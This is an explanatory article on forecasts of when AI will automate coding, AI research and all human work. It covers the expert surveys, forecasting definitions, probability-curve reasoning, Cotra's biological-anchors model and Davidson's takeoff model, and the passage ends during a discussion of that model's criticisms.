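# When AI could speed up science and automate skilled jobs: the forecasts and why they moved earlier

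## What the forecasts are about and how to read them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing the work of a software engineer, a research scientist or every worker in the economy. Timelines come from surveys, forecasting panels, public prediction sites and mathematical models. Governments, companies and safety researchers use them to judge how long they have to prepare. The published dates run from 2027 into the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Much of the rest arises because forecasters predict different events or give dates for different probabilities, such as a 10% or a 50% chance.

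Most of the forecasts come from five groups. AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting; *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them. Superforecasters are people with outstanding measured records at predicting world events, usually over short periods. Specialist modellers, such as those at the AI Futures Project, a research group, build explicit models of AI progress and revise them as data come in. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have an obvious interest in raising money, as 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, points out. Economists focus on how capable AI would affect growth and jobs; *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) polled them alongside AI company staff, policy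 researchers, superforecasters and the public.

### From automated coding to all human work

Transformative AI is the broadest forecasting target. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the name to future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, distinguishes the term, which defines AI by its effects, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which refers to a set of abilities. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most newcomers misunderstand the phrase.

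*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts by a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists of where AI will rank in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies' impact. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 and a 35% chance of being at level 9 or 10.

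AGI roughly means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but nearly every forecaster defines it differently. In February 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put a 50% chance on AGI by 2033. 80,000 Hours criticizes the site's definition as too strict in requiring general robotic skill, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too loose in leaving out long projects and original scientific insight. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

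Because of this kind of dissatisfaction, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps "AGI" as a loose label for several milestones and forecasts each one separately. The table lists three of these milestones, along with the other targets that have a stated threshold of ability, from easiest to hardest.

| Target | What the AI must be able to do | Limit on cost or computing |
|---|---|---|
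| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the programmers of a leading AI company, which would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 5% of the company's computing |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace the researchers too: the company would choose it over a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI | 1% of the company's computing for research, 5% for coding |
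| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute words it | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; as a test, automate 95% of US remote jobs | Any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI computing |
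| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task better than human workers, unaided | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Do every occupation better than human workers, unaided | Cheaper than human workers |

An Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher matter mainly inside AI companies. They differ in "research taste", the AI Futures Project's term for skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. TED-AI also covers the rest of office work. HLMI, read literally, adds all manual work.

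The places of AGI and TED-AI in the table are debatable. TED-AI has to match the top experts, while the institute's AGI only has to beat a very good professional. But a company could build TED-AI and keep it private, in which case the institute's AGI would not exist. HLMI and FAOL have very similar definitions, but AI researchers date them 69 years apart, to 2047 and 2116. This gap may be largely an effect of wording.

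Two forecasts can differ by decades just because they are about different events. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel dated AGI to 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Both could be right, because AI might take over research at one company in 2027 many years before a product on the market outdoes lawyers, accountants and managers alike. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave TED-AI a chance of between 35% and 65% of arriving before 2028, although it requires more ability than the panel's AGI, so they and the panel also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability.

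Charts that put many forecasters on one axis hide differences in what each is forecasting. One of the more careful charts, in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), plots named forecasters under the single definition that machines can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Its compiler concedes that for some of them the definition is "a bit of a stretch". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several quite different periods that people call "timelines", including the time until AI has some effect in the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

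### Able to do the job, cheap enough, and in use

A laboratory may show that an AI system can do a job some time before the system is cheap enough to be worth running, and employers may take years more to reorganise around it. Most timelines estimate only the dates of the first two steps.

Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted a single task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. In their questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), the machine must also be cheaper than the worker.

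AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could be on the market for a while with little effect on payrolls, because the definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a human. Suppose a professional costs $50 an hour and an AI does the same work equally well for $200 an hour. The AI is within the institute's limit of $250 but is too expensive to count toward HLMI. Few employers would replace the professional with it unless they needed the work done overnight or could find nobody to hire.

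Karger and colleagues point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what AI systems can do with a forecast of how fast they spread. To separate the two, they defined slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 only by capability, and counted an ability as achieved only when an AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as humans. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. They reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting new systems into old organisations could all delay real use.

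On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4% chance. Yet the median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year, modestly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run. These answers are compatible if adoption is slow. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they held different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. An economist who forecasts ordinary economic growth in 2030 may therefore expect much the same AI capabilities as a modeller who forecasts upheaval.

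### A single date is one point on a curve

A full timeline is a probability distribution that gives the chance that an event will have happened by each future year. Few people can draw such a curve directly, so Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. They fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each researcher's three points and then averaged the curves. The combined curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

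Reports usually reduce the probability curve to one number, such as the median (the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival) or the mode (the most likely year). For many practical purposes, the probability of arrival by a particular date is more useful than either, and the median is a poor guide to it.

At the end of 2026, two forecasters might both give the end of 2036 as their median but disagree about the chance of arrival by the end of 2030. One thinks a breakthrough could come at any time and gives it the same chance each year until it happens. For the chance over ten years to be 50%, the yearly chance *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is about 6.7%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, or about 24%. The other forecaster extrapolates a steady trend and uses a bell curve centered on the end of 2036, with a standard deviation of three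 years. The end of 2030 is two standard deviations before the center, so this forecaster's chance of arrival by then is only about 2%.

| | Same chance every year | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | 24% | 2% |
| Chance by the end of 2036 (the median) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance by the end of 2046 | 75% | above 99.9% |
| Most likely single year | 2027 | 2036 and 2037, tied |
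| Date by which the chance reaches 90% | early 2060 | late 2040 |

These two forecasts could truthfully be reported as agreeing, but they give very different odds to a government deciding whether to prepare for 2030. One puts the chance of arrival by then at about one in four, and the other at about one in forty-four. Their most likely years are also nearly a decade apart. If the yearly chance is constant, the most likely year is always the next one, because arrival in any later year requires that it hasn't already happened.

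Forecasts tend to be lopsided, with a long tail of late dates. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. Lifland's model had put the 90% date at 2062, and Lifland moved it later by judgment. Shifting probability among such late dates doesn't change the median. On a curve with this shape, the most likely year (the mode) normally falls before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) could therefore build the scenario in *AI 2027* around their most likely year even though their medians were later.

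### Forecasts that come with a condition

Some published dates are conditional, and people often leave out the condition when they repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is an example. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then said when this would happen if it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is a rough calculation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it moves the date of even odds from 2050 to some point between 2050 and 2065.

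For the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". The HLMI forecast of 2047 therefore does not account for wars or collapses that would halt research.

The most important condition for the earliest dates is that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They estimate what is technically possible if companies push ahead, without accounting for the chance that companies or governments choose to slow down. Mowshowitz notes that timelines would lengthen if AI laboratories or governments acted together to slow development.

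To get an overall probability from a forecast that assumes no slowdown, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past the end of that year. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 75% of 60%, or 45%.

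## 2016 to 2024: surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016 with 352 respondents. Katja Grace, who heads the research project AI Impacts, has led three more rounds, with 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in October 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts reported on the last round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In 2016 and 2022 the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more publication venues. They left the questions almost unchanged, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, so the dates from different rounds can be compared.

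In 2019, Zhang and others ran a separate survey of 296 researchers who had presented at the same two conferences, including some who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the group gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2060. The 2016 answer was 2061, but the two surveys defined the event differently. Zhang and others asked about machines that could together do almost all economically relevant tasks, while Grace's question requires every task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against direct comparison for this reason. An easier target should have an earlier date, so the researchers surveyed in 2019 may have been somewhat more cautious than those surveyed in 2016.

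| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years ahead | Even chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | about 2060 (easier definition) | 41 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The 2024 report has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates went on moving earlier.

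In Grace's surveys, the expected wait for HLMI got shorter. The forecast date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, so the wait fell by about seven years, and by 2023 it was down to 24 years. People often complain that AI forecasts always put the event the same distance away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites an analysis in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction, though the dataset was small.

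In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Interpolating between those points gives a chance of about one in six by 2030. The curve for FAOL didn't reach 10% until 2037, so its chance by 2030 was below 10%.

### From three guesses to one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the published dates by fitting a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers and then taking the mean of the resulting curves. Other reasonable methods give different dates.

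If a researcher gives a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50, a gamma curve through those two points implies a chance of about 9% in the first five years. A lognormal curve, another common choice for lopsided quantities, implies about 3% when fitted to the same points. A third answer from the researcher narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, because each curve has only two adjustable parameters and usually can't pass through three points exactly. The choice of curve matters most for the early years, the ones a government preparing for 2030 would care about. Both curves also approach 100% over time, so neither can represent someone who thinks the event may never happen.

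The choice of average can matter even more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2030 at 0%, 1%, 2%, 12% and 60%. The mean is 15% and the median is 2%. The mean gives weight to the researcher who answered 60%, which is reasonable if nobody knows which of the five is right. The median describes the typical researcher, and would still be 2% if the highest answer were 13%. Because Grace and colleagues used the mean, their 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 doesn't show that a typical AI researcher thought it 10% likely. A minority who expected it very soon could account for most of that figure.

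In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and recommends a different summary, which treats the questions on tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) as one. In this summary, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original analysis gave HLMI alone a 50% chance by 2047. Combining HLMI with the much later FAOL forecasts explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it. By 2048 the average curve is at least 50% for HLMI and above 10% for FAOL, so an equal mixture would still give at least 30%. The rest must come from the other choices, such as reporting the median expert instead of the mean.

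Adamczewski's summary also shows how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less. Many respondents seem not to have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked a subset how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

### Small changes of wording, large changes of date

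The surveys asked half of the respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If people had a settled view of the future, the two methods would produce about the same curve. In 2023, the respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who gave probabilities put that date at 2057. Only the form of the question explains this 17-year difference. Naming years also produced earlier forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the published date of 2047.

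The gap between HLMI and FAOL is four times as large. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a human should be able to do every occupation too, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put FAOL 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023. Different people answered the two questions (in 2023, 1,714 got the one on tasks and 774 the one on occupations), but the organisers assigned them at random, so differences between the groups can't explain a gap of decades in all three surveys.

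Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause and offer several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science. To account for the whole gap, though, respondents would have to think a disruption that held up AI for decades more likely than not.
- The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case may have pushed their dates back.
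- Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Others may have answered when employers would actually replace everyone, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The last two seem the most plausible explanations for a gap of this size, because each makes the question about a later event. Another result supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance AI had covered in their own area since they began working in it. At that rate, the median time remaining would be 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But human-level performance in one research area is a narrower target than automating every job, and the calculation assumes a constant rate of progress. When asked about that rate, 60% of respondents said their area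 had advanced faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said the first half.

Later writers sometimes unintentionally remove the puzzle by misstating the definition of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes HLMI in this survey as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That definition would make a long wait between HLMI and full automation unsurprising, but the survey asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

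The FAOL date has also moved in ways that are hard to connect with events. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. Over the next year the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. A steady change in views about AI would not move the answers to two nearly identical questions in opposite directions. Few respondents seem to hold a firm belief about when machines could do all human work, and they seem to construct an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Neither 2047 nor 2116 should therefore be trusted much as a date. A shift between two rounds with the same wording is better evidence, because any bias from the wording should affect both rounds.

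### Thirteen years earlier in one year

The largest such shift for HLMI came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. During that time, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then the more capable GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released its first two Claude models. Many researchers and public figures signed two widely publicized letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to consider regulation.

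The opinion of the field appears to have changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The organisers went from two publication venues to six and nearly quadrupled the sample, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. They also found that chance was very unlikely to have produced the change among respondents who had named years (p = 0.0001). The way the question was asked doesn't explain the change either, because even the later of the two 2023 dates, 2057, is earlier than the combined date from 2022.

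Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than the forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both years. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. The dates for all four named occupations moved earlier. The shift for tasks was smaller partly because respondents expected most of them within ten years, and a date that close has little room to move. But one year in ten is still a smaller proportion than the 13 years in 37 for HLMI.

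The forecasts may have moved earlier because ChatGPT gave researchers evidence that one system could learn many kinds of work, which would matter more for "every task" than for any single task. Or the publicity may have made a distant event feel closer. The survey can't separate these explanations, but AI's later progress suggests that the researchers moved their forecasts in the right direction.

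Grace and colleagues compared the dates for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with those in the newer rounds. The dates were later for 15 tasks and earlier for only three. In 2019, by contrast, respondents to a survey by Zhang and others expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. One possible reason for the later dates is that the organisers kept every old task on the list, including any they thought AI had already achieved, and respondents could only give future dates. Someone asked in 2023 about a task that AI had mastered in 2020 could not answer "2020", so the expected date for such a task could only move later.

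### Researchers' forecasts for their own work

The 2023 respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks on the list to be feasible within ten years. They thought AI would probably be able to build an entire payment-processing website by 2028, and to download and fine-tune a language model without help. Most of the tasks that they put further off were research. They gave these dates for an even chance:

| Task | Years from 2023 |
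|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Research and write such a paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. The forecast of 27 years from 2023 pointed to 2050, but Brune and van Erven (2026) note in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* that AI systems had given substantial help in resolving one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, by November 2026. One early result can't refute a forecast that gave some probability to every year, but it does suggest that AI experts can be wrong by decades even about work close to their own.

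Respondents also expected jobs like their own to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues sorted the write-in answers about which existing occupation would take longest to automate. Computer and mathematical jobs came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. This may be because people see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's. But AI researcher was the only one of the four named occupations with an earlier forecast automation date in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The dates for surgeons, salespeople and truck drivers moved later.

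The order matters because automated research could speed up everything else. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will accelerate further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that the pace of technology would rise dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% two years after HLMI and 60% thirty years after. These medians had barely changed since 2016. The typical researcher in 2023 therefore expected HLMI much sooner than before, but didn't expect the transformation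 after it to be any faster.

### Who answered and how well they can forecast

In 2023 the organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Critics have called that too few. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fell as the invitation list grew, which implies about 10% for a list of this size. A larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and others had a response rate of 4%. People who quit partway can't have distorted the results much, since 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

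Although the response rate was normal, 85% of the invited researchers didn't reply, and they could hold different views from those who did. The organisers tried to limit this bias by paying respondents, sending repeated reminders and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date slightly earlier. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to respond, but they made up only around a tenth of the population, so this could have only a small effect.

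Much of the public criticism concerns another part of the survey, its questions about human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how these questions are framed. AI Impacts answers that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole sample. This is a good reply to the charge that worried people skewed the risk figures, but it doesn't show whether people who expect rapid progress were more eager to answer questions about dates. A better response rate also can't correct for the fact that people who doubt AI will amount to much are less likely to become AI researchers, which the 2026 review of forecasting methods lists among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

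A more basic objection is that the researchers lack forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues accept this, and add that their respondents may also know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. AI Impacts defends the surveys by arguing that any policy on a technology, including leaving it alone, rests on a guess about how it will develop, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. This argument supports consulting the surveys, whose results Grace recommends treating as rough estimates, but it doesn't support preferring them to forecasters with measured records, whom other projects have surveyed repeatedly. Grace agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better still.

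Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress the least. The differences were fairly small, and some answers suggested that people had misunderstood the question. But computing is also the input that outsiders can most easily measure and project, so a forecaster could use it to estimate a date without asking researchers for one.

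## 2020 to 2023: dates derived from computing power

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s started from computing power. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation was needed to train a transformative AI model, then projected the year in which somebody could afford it. Cotra released the work in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asking readers not to share the key graphs on their own.

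Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Computation is easy to measure, and *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives two other reasons for basing a forecast on it. Many of the ideas behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them. Researchers had also found in experiments that models follow "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computation that goes into a model and how well it performs.

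### Six comparisons with brains and evolution

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra estimated how much computation went into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training. On Cotra's figures, one brain performs roughly 10²⁷ operations from birth to age 32. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. At the other extreme, training includes the brain's evolution. If about 10²¹ animals were alive at any given time since the first neurons, each computing as much as a nematode worm, the total is around 10⁴¹ operations.

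The other comparisons are based on the brain's processing power and the amount of training data a machine of that power would need. Their results depend heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, roughly how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A language model can be assessed after each word, but a model learning to run a research project might have to work for months before each assessment, so training it would take far more computing power.

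| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Middle estimate, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, 1 to 1,000 seconds per lesson | 10³² | 65% for all three horizons |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | – |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | – |
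| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are much too low | Higher | 10% |

The evolution figure is ten trillion times the lifetime figure, and a horizon of a billion seconds is more than thirty years. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

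### From a requirement to a date

These requirements apply to the algorithms of 2020. To estimate when a developer could meet them, Cotra projected three trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result. Spending on the largest training run would rise sharply until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

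Combining the requirements with the trends gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. Cotra thought the early probabilities were too high because the model left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and the later ones too low because researchers would have decades to find other ways to build transformative AI.

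A simplified version of the calculation starts with GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and sets the requirement at 10³⁴, about 33 billion times as many. If computing prices halve every 2.5 years, algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years, each year brings 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings. The largest training run, measured in operations using 2020 algorithms, therefore grows by a factor of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, each year. At that rate, it reaches the requirement after about 27 years, in 2047.

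The date moves to 2049 if the requirement is ten times larger and to 2044 if it is ten times smaller. Each factor of ten shifts the date by only about two and a half years because the growth is exponential. A forecaster can therefore misjudge the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand and still be within eight years of the right date, if the growth rates are correct.

### Cotra's revisions

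Two years later Cotra had moved the median forward by a decade and nearly doubled the chance of arrival by 2030.

| Chance of transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | About 8% | 15% |
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| By 2050 | About 50% | 60% |
| Median | 2050 | 2040 |

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) lists Cotra's reasons for the shift roughly in order of importance, starting with a change in which ability was being forecast. The 2020 report was about a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because that would speed up the development of everything else. If AI developers needed ten more years to build an artificial scientist, and a tool made them ten times faster, they would need only one year. Part of the ten-year shift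 therefore comes from forecasting an easier milestone, so it doesn't show that Cotra expected any given ability ten years sooner.

The easier target also made training with relatively little compute look more plausible. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does, which might take long-horizon training. Cotra had seen little evidence that models could be trained to learn this way with less compute than before. But a system that mainly writes code and runs AI experiments might not need this ability, so Cotra gave significant weight to a new possibility, that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

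The remaining reasons concerned trends. Profitable AI products would attract more research funding than a simple extrapolation predicted. Progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, and deep learning had not stalled. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the simplified calculation, correcting that alone moves the date two and a half years earlier.

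Cotra acknowledged two pressures that could have biased the new forecast. Changing a forecast a lot invites doubts about the old one, which favors small revisions. But most of Cotra's friends and colleagues expected AI soon, which favored earlier dates. For two years Cotra had constantly heard that the 2020 dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although most economists and AI researchers would probably have called them too early.

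Cotra has since published shorter-term forecasts but no new median. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be close to fully automated by the end of the year and a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts across the board. Research would count as close to fully automated if a leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose no more than a quarter of its speed. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra still thought 10% was about right and called full automation much more likely within three to five years. By August, the milestones Cotra had predicted for 2026 were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), but Cotra saw no need to mechanically raise the probabilities of the larger developments. The milestones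 had been chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Davidson's model: AI that helps to build AI

Cotra's trends ran on at fixed rates however capable AI became. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, let AI take over part of AI research before it could do all of it, so that progress speeds up along the way. The model works in "effective compute", which counts a gain in efficiency as though it were extra hardware:

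effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer gets twice the effective compute from the same chips. The growth rates of the three factors add together, as the doublings did in the simplified calculation.

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though anything from 10 to 100 million times as much seemed plausible.

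Davidson called the evidence for that figure weakly informative. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as its predecessor, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. A comparison of human brain sizes and IQ scores suggests a factor of only about 100.

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in a research laboratory. The staff can concentrate on the other half and finish it twice as fast, so output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, but the human half then limits total output. Under Davidson's best guess for how strong this limit is, output rises at most eightfold. If AI does 75% of the tasks, output rises between fourfold and about sixtyfold.

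In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from 20% to full automation would take about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five with AI's help. Across many runs with different assumptions, the median was three years, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from under one year to more than twelve. Davidson's median date for AI able to do virtually all cognitive tasks was 2043, while Cotra's framework gave 2053 with the same training requirements. Part of the ten-year difference comes from larger training budgets and the possibility of getting more out of a model by running it on huge numbers of chips.

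Davidson left out shortages of training data and delays between building a system and using it. He also had to guess how much AI would speed up research, which companies have since begun to measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the later AI Futures Model keeps the central idea by setting an amount of effective compute that the Automated Coder requires.

### The criticisms, and where the forecast went wrong

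The anchors drew the most objections. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes its "ecumenical" approach as the main problem. Cotra gave every anchor some weight instead of choosing between them, although the highest is about ten trillion times the lowest. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replies that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. That is a fair defense of the median, but not of the 8% chance by 2030, which came from the lowest requirements because a developer could not have met the others by then.

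One of those low requirements, the lifetime anchor, now looks wrong, because Grok 4 appears to have exceeded its middle estimate without transforming the economy. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, the same result would have taken about 10²⁹ operations with the methods of 2020, which is ten times the middle estimate.

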